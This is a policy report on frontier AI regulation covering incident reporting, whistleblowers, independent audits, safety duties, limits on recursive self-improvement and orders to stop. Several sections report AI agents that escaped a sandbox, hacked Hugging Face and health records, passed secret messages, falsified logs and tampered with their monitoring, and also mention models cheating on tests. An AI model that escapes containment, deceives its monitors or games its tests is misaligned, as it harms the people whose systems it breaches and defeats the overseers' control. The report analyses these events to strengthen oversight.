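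SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Unauthorised access to health records is not bodily injury, and the public account does not show that the agent deceived OpenAI. The EU's category for fundamental rights concerns EU law, so a breach of privacy in Australia does not fit it easily, although the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches might apply if this one was serious enough. AB 1 and the FRONTIER Act would probably cover the breach if the agent had escaped OpenAI's control. If it had followed a user's instructions, coverage would depend on how the final law defined loss of control.

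Even a report filed on time would have gone to Sacramento, Washington or Brussels, and the Australian government might still not have heard about the incident. Data breach laws may not fill this gap, because they usually require the organisation that holds the data to notify people, and it cannot do so until it discovers the breach. A legislature could solve this by also requiring developers to tell victims promptly, wherever they are. Victims also need this information to claim damages.

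### Near misses and under-reporting

Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Mission Local reported that the company had detected irregular activity as early as May. By OpenAI's account, the agents' message board had disappeared and returned once before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to report such near misses, an outside expert might have asked why the agents were communicating before the agents harmed anyone.

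Nobody knows how many similar events have gone unreported. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI had entered other organisations' systems without permission, but only after OpenAI's announcement. Reuters later linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not cover these incidents either, according to Mission Local.

Voluntary disclosure also puts more open companies at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena observe that a company that describes its failures attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. Mandatory reporting reduces that disadvantage, but a company may still avoid looking closely at its own systems if every problem it finds brings trouble.

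American aviation treats accidents and near misses differently. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses, including their own mistakes, to a confidential scheme run by NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

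AI regulators could adopt part of this arrangement. Arnold and Llerena suggest allowing companies to anonymise and combine some reports, so that they do not suffer for finding problems. Anonymity would work less well than in aviation, however, because there are thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers. Readers could soon work out which developer had reported an incident such as 700 agents hacking another company.

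### Sorting the reports

A broad duty to report incidents can produce more reports than anyone can use. For example, models often cheat on tests, and most of that cheating harms nobody outside the company. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable. That limit is sensible, but the report form requires just four short answers, so the present definition is much narrower than it needs to be.

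Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on whether an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about risk. An event could qualify because it was unexpected, showed advanced ability in an area such as biology or hacking, or involved a failed safeguard. They would require only brief reports for this wide range of events, with more demanding disclosures for the gravest. They also want agencies to have limited power to revise the list of reportable events, because an event that is surprising in 2026 may be routine by 2028.

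The receiving office could sort reports by how soon they need a response. If an attack is still in progress, an official needs to be on the phone within the hour. An agent that escapes by an unfamiliar route needs a technical expert's attention within days, while the fiftieth case of a model cheating in a familiar way can wait for a quarterly summary. The rules should also require companies to group events with a common cause in one report. Otherwise, a company could file 700 reports about 700 agents and bury the important facts.

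California's law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from developers but lets it choose whether to review those from the public. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The office will have to compete with the developers that file reports for staff who can do the sorting.

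### Who else learns about an incident

Incident reports in California are exempt from the state's public records law. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. This report would not include incidents that no developer or member of the public had reported.

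Arnold and Llerena accept the need for some secrecy but want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies and publish information when it is safe. Much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face hack came from people outside government who read the public accounts and asked about missing details, such as how secure the sandbox had been and how long OpenAI had taken to detect the breach. California would not require an incident report to include either of these details.

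Governments also need to share information about incidents that cross borders. The EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements. Some American state laws, by contrast, limit what officials can do with companies' assessments of internal use, even when those assessments would interest federal security agencies.

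### Whistleblower protection

An employee may know about an incident that the company has failed to report, or disagree with its decision that no report was due. SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from speaking up. It protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

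SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a covered role who can investigate or correct the problem. The protections do not cover reports to journalists or public appeals. Mission Local reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed one such appeal, a letter calling for slower development.

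Large developers must also provide an internal channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. An employee who uses it receives monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the disclosures at least every quarter, except for anyone the employee has accused. This makes it harder for senior managers to claim later that they were not told.

The California Legislature has made retaliation easier for employees to prove in court. The employee must show that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can block the punishment while the case continues, and an employee who wins may recover legal fees.

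These protections are strong, but they cover few people. An engineer who maintains OpenAI's computers and notices that agents are leaving each other secret messages would not be covered unless managing safety risks is part of the engineer's job. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of the law, but the company may not have broken any law. Even a safety researcher might struggle to show that the messages posed a danger to more than 50 people. The high threshold for catastrophic risk therefore weakens both incident reporting and the protection of employees who could expose a failure to report.

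*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualified for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act, can protect a wider group that includes contractors, former workers and job applicants as well as employees. It still requires a suspected breach, so it may not protect someone who reports a danger that violates no rule.

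The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, including insufficient protection for whistleblowers and the lack of mandatory incident reporting. These two gaps make each other worse. Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute, still depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, so if a company does not disclose an incident, the government may have to rely on an employee who has little protection for speaking up.

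AB 1's sponsor says the bill would strengthen California's whistleblower protections. If its lower threshold for catastrophic risk also applied to the whistleblower rules, an employee would need to show a danger of only one death or serious injury, instead of more than 50. The engineer who first noticed the messages would benefit more if the protections covered everyone who works on frontier models, including contractors.

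## Independent checking of developers' claims

Laws on frontier AI rely heavily on documents that developers write about themselves. An employee can expose a false document, but only after noticing the problem and deciding to take a personal risk. Independent evaluators are outsiders whose job is to look for such problems. Illinois will require large developers to hire them, California has passed two laws to regulate them, and several companies began inviting them in in 2026. Their access limits what they can find, and how far to trust them depends largely on who chose them and who pays them.

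### Testing, framework review and legal audit

People use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely for three different jobs.

| Check | Question | What the evaluator needs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | What can the model do? | The model, preferably without its safeguards, plus time and tools | Whether the company manages the model carefully |
| Framework review | Did the developer do what its safety framework promises? | Internal records, test results and interviews with staff | Whether the promises were good enough |
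| Legal audit | Did the developer meet its duties under the law? | The same records, plus incident files and unredacted documents | Whether the law covers the dangers that matter |

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a capability tester would have measured whether the model could work alone for long periods. A framework reviewer would have looked for the safeguards OpenAI's framework called for and asked who decided they were unnecessary. A legal auditor would have needed the reviewer's findings, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The auditor would also have checked whether OpenAI's public statements were misleading.

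A weak framework is easy to comply with, so someone also has to judge the framework itself. The federal FRONTIER Act would have outside experts evaluate whether companies' frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026) that supports the bill.

Evaluators can also check a developer's test results, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, distinguishes two ways of doing so. An outsider can confirm an assessment by examining the developer's methods and perhaps repeating its tests, or test the assessment's robustness by using different methods. Repeating a test catches errors and exaggeration, but a model that recognised the test the first time will probably recognise it again.

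### What different levels of access reveal

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. An evaluator with the least access can only send the model questions and read the answers, as a customer would. If the model refuses to help with a weapon, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard has blocked the answer. The evaluator can find out by testing a version without safeguards. An evaluator with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it does not normally show.

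Even good access leaves uncertainty. Suppose an evaluator tries 300 times to get dangerous instructions from a model and fails every time. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This is still about 5% when p is 1%. By the usual statistical standard, the test cannot rule out that the model helps once in 100 attempts, and someone who tried such a model 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator is as skilful as a real attacker. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) thought the science was not yet mature enough for independent tests to certify a system as safe, but it considered the tests critical for encouraging companies to improve safety.

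Auditors who review a sample of records can also miss rare misconduct. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks in a year and tamper with their monitoring in 200 of them. An auditor who reads 500 logs at random has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case, and would have to read about 15,000 to have a 95% chance. Reading more logs would not help if the agents had falsified them, as some of OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident. An evaluator who can search the company's systems and question its engineers has a much better chance of finding the tampering.

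*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels to show how thorough a check was, ranging from an audit of a system over a fixed period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. These levels would make it harder for a company to present a week of testing as a full audit. The paper also found that even the best current assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

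### Government testers

A government institute has no customer to please, can work with classified information about weapons, and can compare several companies' models. But officials may come under political pressure to be lenient with an important industry, and government salaries rarely match those at AI companies.

Britain has the expertise to check developers' claims but no legal right of access to their models. The AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that this does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of independent verification as separate gaps, and recommended action on both. Even with statutory access, the institute could not check every claim companies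 make.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when a provider's documents are not enough to assess compliance, or when the Commission is investigating systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. This power is most useful once officials already suspect a problem.

For routine checks, the EU relies on its Code of Practice. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process, or the provider searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. In the second case, the provider must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code also calls for "appropriate"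 access without specifying what that means in practice.

### Auditors that the developer hires

From 2028, Illinois SB 315 will require each large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. An analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) describes the terms. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The auditor's report has to cover:

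- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them;
- the company's internal controls;
- the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed;
- the people who carried out the audit and any conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor signs the report. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read it, while the public gets a high-level summary from the developer.

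This arrangement costs the state little and can begin without a new agency. It also requires more than California does. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits, with the results going to the attorney general, but legislators removed that requirement. The Illinois audit mainly concerns compliance, so a developer with a weak framework could still receive a good report. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which barely exist for AI.

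Payment is a bigger problem, as accountants learned from Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid the company's true debts, and its staff later destroyed Enron documents as federal regulators began to investigate. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

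Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, and required lead audit partners to rotate every five years. It also created a board to inspect auditors, funded by a levy on public companies and brokers. Companies still pay their own auditors. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, although they select many audits because of their apparent risk.

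There is good evidence for assigning auditors independently instead of letting companies choose and pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment at some of these factories, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to measure than catastrophic AI risk. Even so, the result suggests that a legislature should think hard before letting developers pick their auditors.

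A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, so no single company could end an evaluator's funding over a bad report. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the fund's founders and supply the first money. But the Forum belongs to the companies, so a legislature that adopts the idea should put someone else in charge of the payments.

### Licensed verification bodies in California and Congress

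A state can also approve a list of verifiers and let developers choose from it. California took this approach with two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, the bill bars registered auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while auditing it, and from taking on an audit if a financial, business or other interest would impair their objectivity. It also protects whistleblowers who work for auditors. The state can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

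SB 813 sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes a voluntary scheme under the state's Government Operations Agency, starting on 1 January 2027. The organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will help to identify safety standards.

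Neither law requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit. California has regulated the auditors first and may require developers to use them later. That order makes some sense, because business groups had opposed AB 1405 partly by arguing that AI auditing had no common standards, few resources and no system for disciplining bad auditors. But it also lets the companies that most need checking avoid audits.

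As of June 2026, SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise across medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. An earlier version of the bill might have protected developers from civil liability when a private body had certified their models, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*.

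Giving certified developers legal immunity would weaken audits. If a certificate protects a developer in court, the developer has a strong reason to find the most lenient certifier, and strict certifiers will lose business. The certificate also describes the model as it was on one date, and the developer may later give it new tools or weaken its safeguards. A state that wants to reward audits could let courts consider an audit as evidence of care without letting it decide the case.

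In Congress, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors have also published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, a federal center would license verification organisations, set rules on their conflicts of interest and suspend violators. Large developers would have to hire one of these organisations every six months to check whether they were complying and whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate. The organisation would get timely access to unredacted material, staff and records. The center would review its findings and could refer a case for enforcement. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that nobody had yet formally introduced the draft.

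Under this design, the organisation answers the right question about the framework, and the government can see the answer. The design's weakness is that the developer still chooses the organisation and could replace a strict one after six months.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for an extended period, with much the same access as its staff. The role resembles that of the resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations, who work on site for the federal regulator. The evaluator can question a decision while the developer is still making it and follow up an odd result the next day.

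Companies have begun to try independent checking voluntarily. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September. Without a law requiring that access, only OpenAI can decide whether to provide it.

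A developer can also decide whether to invite an evaluator back. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reported that Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they had to be careful because "we want them to let us back in". An evaluator can give in to this pressure without falsifying anything, by leaving out an embarrassing question.

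Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would have the state assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers, so a company could not keep out an evaluator for writing a critical report. Her office's summary of the bill does not specify who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or to whom they would report. Those details matter about as much as who assigns the evaluators. A state-assigned evaluator whose salary depended on the developer, or who could see only what the developer's lawyers approved, would be little better than one the developer had invited.

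The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, suggests good answers to each:

- **Pay.** Evaluators receive no payment that depends on their findings, and their funding continues if they criticise the company.
- **Access.** They see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and can speak to staff alone.
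- **Reporting.** They have a direct line to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and on limited grounds, such as security and privacy.

A state law should add a direct line to the regulator. A board may read a troubling report and decide to do nothing.

In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for mandatory independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, and for powers to order an emergency shutdown.

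### Conflicts of interest among independent evaluators

The organisations most able to check developers' claims have ties to the industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces links between the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members, AI companies and a small group of donors. The head of Guidelight, one of the members, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

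Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) finds several gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's standard on independence. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. It also lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and it cannot stop the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation.

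These ties do not prove that anyone has softened a finding. METR's finding about the faked logs reflected badly on OpenAI, a company it hoped to keep working with. But conflict rules matter even when evaluators are honest, because readers cannot see the findings an evaluator left out. AB 1405's ban on job-seeking during an audit helps, and a waiting period afterwards would also cover evaluators who expect an offer as soon as the report is finished.

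A law that barred everyone who had ever worked for a frontier company from checking developers' claims would exclude much of the available expertise, because many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at such a company. More of these people could do the work if the ban lasted only a year or two and covered only their former employer and its close competitors.

### Shortages, late access and secrets

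METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which shows how few organisations can check developers' claims. If METR overlooks a danger at one company, it may well overlook the same danger at the other. The AI Evaluator Forum therefore wants each company to use several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements.

A legal duty could increase the supply of auditors by creating steady demand, as the Fortune commentary argues. Engineers and security researchers are more likely to train as AI auditors if they expect the work to last. But a duty that starts too soon could produce hurried audits by firms that know little about AI. Illinois's delay until 2028 gives auditors time to prepare, and a legislature could use such a period to fund training and test methods. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, published standards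 and possibly a licensing system. Governments can also recruit, and someone who helped write Ziosi and colleagues' report on SB 53 now works at California's Office of Emergency Services.

The timing of access affects what a check can prevent. If a company releases a model in February and its annual auditor reports in December, customers may have moved on to a successor by then. Testing just before release can also come too late, because a model can do harm while it is still internal, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The best time for a first check is before a developer begins using a powerful model internally, with further checks when it adds tools or changes the safeguards. AB 1 would require developers to assess their models before internal use and again before release, and embedded evaluators could check that they did.

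Companies reasonably worry that giving evaluators deep access could expose model weights, training methods or customers' data. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the company's own computers and never copying the weights. Anthropic's June proposal would forbid evaluators from copying, keeping or disclosing confidential information, but would otherwise leave them largely free to publish, including criticism of how the company behaved during the review. A broad non-disclosure agreement would protect the same confidential information, but it would also conceal much that is merely embarrassing to the company.

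*Position* (2025), a paper on testing proprietary AI systems, argues that an evaluation is hard to trust unless it protects the evaluator's privacy as well as the developer's. For example, if a developer can see the test questions, it can train the model to answer them. Running the test on computers that neither side fully controls would help, but the evaluator would still need the developer's cooperation to be sure it was testing the right model.

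### A checklist for judging independence

A verification scheme deserves more trust the more of these questions have a satisfactory answer:

1. **Choice.** Does someone other than the developer choose the evaluator? If the developer chooses, does a regulator license the candidates and inspect their work?
2. **Dismissal.** Can the developer dismiss the evaluator, or decline to renew the contract, after a critical report?
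3. **Payment.** Does the money come from a levy or common fund, and is it the same whatever the evaluator finds?
4. **Other interests.** Do the rules cover shares, consulting work, donors, recent jobs and future ones, for the individuals as well as their organisation?
5. **Question.** Does the evaluator judge whether the safeguards are adequate, or only whether the developer followed its own rules?
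6. **Access.** Can the evaluator see what the company's own risk staff see, test a version without safeguards and interview employees alone?
7. **Timing.** Does the work begin before the company uses a model internally, and continue when the model or its safeguards change?
8. **Reporting.** Does the full report go directly to a regulator, and can the evaluator publish the main findings without the developer's permission?
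9. **Secrets.** Do confidentiality rules protect specific information, such as weights and customer data, instead of anything the developer would prefer to hide?
10. **Competence.** Does the evaluator have relevant technical expertise, and does anyone repeat a sample of its work?
11. **Consequences.** Can a regulator act on a bad result, and does a good one leave courts free to hold the developer responsible for harm?

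## Safety standards, orders to stop and penalties

An evaluator may find that a developer has followed its own safety framework exactly and that its model is still dangerous. California could do little about that under SB 53, because developers choose most of what goes into their frameworks. A substantive safety duty removes part of that choice by setting in law what the developer must achieve or avoid. A developer can then break the law even if it has kept all its own commitments.

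California is now considering duties of this kind, two years after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In September 2026 the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and AI agents working to defeat companies' security. Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived the "kill switch" from SB 1047.

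### Three forms of safety duty

Traffic law combines three forms of duty. A car's brakes must pass a test written by the state, drivers must take reasonable care, and nobody may exceed the speed limit. For AI, the equivalents are a safety standard set by the state, a general duty to prevent harm, and a limit on a specific activity. The table gives an example of what each duty might require at three stages.

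| Stage | State standard | General duty | Limit on an activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the weights to a set level and demonstrate a working shutdown procedure | Identify the harms the model might cause and plan precautions | Keep research within a permitted share of computing power |
| Before internal use | Pass a set test of containment | Check whether the model's abilities call for stronger precautions | Wait until a required delay has passed |
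| Before release | Pass set tests, with an independent evaluator confirming the results | Be able to justify the remaining risk | Nothing more, unless the limit covers release |

A company can plan for a standard, and an inspector can check whether the company meets it. A general duty is harder to check but covers dangers that nobody foresaw when the law passed. A limit can help even when nobody knows how to make a model safe, because it only requires the developer to do less of something or do it later.

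### A standard set by the state

In November 2026 the Governor of California published recommendations that would have the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards. Developers would have to undergo independent testing and have verified procedures for shutting down their models. Four outside experts, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, advised on the report.

The recommendations specify who should write the standards but leave most of the content open. A containment standard, for example, might require a developer to hire outside specialists to spend a fixed time trying to get an agent out of the sandbox. The developer could not test a model's hacking ability until it had closed every escape route they found. Under such a standard, OpenAI would have had to do this before the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, whatever its own framework required.

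The main objection is that officials may choose the wrong test. If each company designs its own safeguards, one company's mistake may not affect the others, but a mistake in a state standard affects them all. A company that has passed the required test also has less reason to look for dangers the test doesn't cover. A legislature can reduce these problems by writing the required result into the statute and letting an agency update the tests. For example, the statute could require that agents in a hacking test be unable to reach outside systems. The agency could also accept a different method if the developer proved that it worked at least as well.

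Another difficulty is that the proposed baseline would apply to all AI companies. A company that adapts a small model to sort invoices does not need a containment test designed for hundreds of hacking agents. Unless the legislature sets thresholds or writes much lighter standards for smaller developers, the law would no longer be targeted at developers of the most capable systems.

AB 1 is narrower. Newsweek reports that it would apply only to frontier developers and require them to address severe threats as well as assess them. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, says it includes recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. The state's Department of Justice is co-sponsoring the bill, which it does for only a handful of bills a year.

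### A general duty to prevent harm

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already places a general duty on providers of models with systemic risk. Besides testing the model and assessing its risks, they must mitigate those risks and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. A provider that found a serious danger and disclosed it accurately, but did nothing about it, would therefore break the law.

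The Act does not prescribe particular safeguards. A provider can follow the Code of Practice or use another method that it can show is adequate. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, which may be before training ends. But the Act mainly regulates models on the EU market, so it is less certain to apply to a model that a company keeps for its own research.

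Britain may adopt broader rules. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm, alongside targeted rules for known risks, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. It thought none of these would be enough alone. It also found that Britain had too few controls on training and internal use, and did not require proof of safety before release.

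No developer could meet an absolute duty to prevent harm, because any widely used product will sometimes hurt someone. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is more realistic and requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". A prosecuted employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A similar rule would suit AI, because the developer holds most of the evidence. After an escape like the one at OpenAI, the company would have to prove that a stronger sandbox had not been practicable, and the regulator would not have to prove that it had.

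Companies can fairly object that such a duty does not tell them in advance what to do. After an accident, the precaution that would have prevented it looks obvious, even if it was one of hundreds the developer might have taken. A cautious company may delay a useful model for little benefit, while a less cautious one may treat whatever its competitors do as "reasonable".

Official guidance and a decision about how much risk is acceptable would both help with this. The committee listed the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds as the first gap in British policy, and argued that a government accountable to Parliament must ultimately make these decisions. Without them, a general duty mostly leaves the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, to a judge.

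### Limits on AI research done by AI

The proposed limits mainly target recursive self-improvement, which the California recommendations define as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. If AI systems do most of the research needed to build their successors, each generation may arrive faster than the last, leaving people less time to find and fix its faults. The recommendations would give the state power to cap the development and use of such systems.

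That definition is hard to enforce. AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, and a company could have an employee approve each day's work with a click, then argue that a human had taken part. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, avoids this problem by regulating computing power and time, which are easier to measure. Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 7 December 2026.

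*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would apply from 1 April 2027 to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous twelve months and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

The bill's compute cap would limit the share of its computing power a developer could use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank. A cap on the share slows a company down at first but doesn't limit how much research it can eventually do. Suppose a company has a million chips, uses 600,000 for research, and the legislature sets the cap at 40%. The company would have to move 200,000 chips to other work, such as serving customers, which would cut its research computing by a third. But if it then bought another million chips, it could use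 800,000 for research, more than before the law.

The bill's deployment lag would stop a developer from using a new model to automate its research until some time after the last change to the model's weights. The developer could still train and evaluate the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. If the delay were six months, a developer that finished a model on 1 May could sell access to it that day but could not use it to help design the next model until 1 November. Researchers would have to use older models in the meantime, so the delay would matter most once AI was doing nearly all the research.

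Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, doing research and serving customers. The reports would include surveys of employees on how much AI speeds up their work. From July 2027 the Office of Emergency Services could set further limits, or require a minimum share of computing power for safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

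Lifland and colleagues support the bill, and they advised one of its co-sponsors, but they also found several ways around it:

- Both limits exempt models trained with 10²⁵ operations or less. Training methods are improving so quickly that a new model below that line may outperform the older, larger models the delay would allow.
- Each developer chooses how to count operations. Suppose 400,000 chips do research and 600,000 serve customers, so research uses 40% of the chips. If the customer chips do simpler arithmetic at twice the speed, research accounts for only 25% of the operations.
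- A startup could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without any delay, and the results might find their way back to the developer.
- Independent verification of the reports would begin only on 1 October 2028, eighteen months after the cap.

The legislature could fix most of these faults by removing the exemption for small models, requiring one method of counting, and letting the regulator inspect the records from the start. Separating safety work from other research is harder, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and better at research. A company near its cap would have a strong incentive to classify that training as safety work.

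The strongest objection is that these limits would slow useful research along with dangerous research, while developers outside California's reach carried on. Supporters reply that there is little time left to prepare. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. Lifland and colleagues hope the bill would gain about a year, though they call that quite optimistic. Mowshowitz endorsed the bill. A year earlier he would not have, because he feared the state might apply it badly or too aggressively, but he now considers that risk worth taking.

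Some people at the affected companies agree that the law should restrict this research. Newsweek reports that a Microsoft white paper called for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research, and Mowshowitz lists several OpenAI employees who favour SB 27, though one had doubts about capping a share of computing power. Other legislators want to go further, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

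The case for SB 27 depends heavily on forecasts that could be wrong in either direction, which is a good reason to make its limits expire after two or three years unless the legislature renews them. The April start date may slip, because California statutes normally take effect in the January after they pass. Starting in April would require an urgency measure passed by two-thirds of each house. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation.

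### Orders to stop

If a company's AI agents are breaking into hospital networks, a regulator needs the authority to make the company stop them immediately, without first negotiating or going to court. AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says the agency could also order a company to disclose information about an incident.

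The November recommendations combine a similar power with the duty to have a verified shutdown procedure. Both are necessary, because an order achieves nothing if the developer cannot carry it out. A large developer may run copies of a model in dozens of data centres, some belonging to other companies, and its agents may have copied files or started programs on computers it doesn't control. It should test in a drill whether it can stop all the copies, agents and programs.

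No regulator can recall a model once its weights are public, so the British committee wants stronger safeguards before any irreversible release, as well as a power to restrict or halt deployment. This power would not reach as far as California's because most of the leading developers are in the United States or China. A British regulator could block a model's use in Britain but would struggle to stop its training abroad.

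A state also can't order a company to stop an attack that neither of them knows about. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch. California could still have suspended similar tests afterwards, until OpenAI had shown that its new sandbox worked.

A mistaken order to stop could harm businesses and public services, which may depend on the model and in some cases may be using it to defend their networks. An official might also threaten a shutdown for political reasons, to punish a company for criticising the government or to help a rival. The US Commerce Department's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that governments will use such powers.

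Time limits reduce the cost of a mistaken order. Suppose suspending a model costs its developer and customers $100 million a day, and the feared attack would cause $100 billion in damage. A three-day order costs $300 million, so it is worthwhile if it has at least a 0.3% chance of preventing the attack. A 90-day order costs $9 billion and would need at least a 9% chance. An official can reasonably issue a short order on weak evidence but should have to produce much stronger evidence to extend it.

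A right of appeal also helps, but it should not let a company keep a dangerous model running during the appeal. British workplace law takes a sensible approach. An employer who appeals against an inspector's notice about a less urgent breach does not have to comply until the tribunal decides. If the inspector has banned work that risks serious injury, the ban usually stays in force during the appeal, although the tribunal can suspend it.

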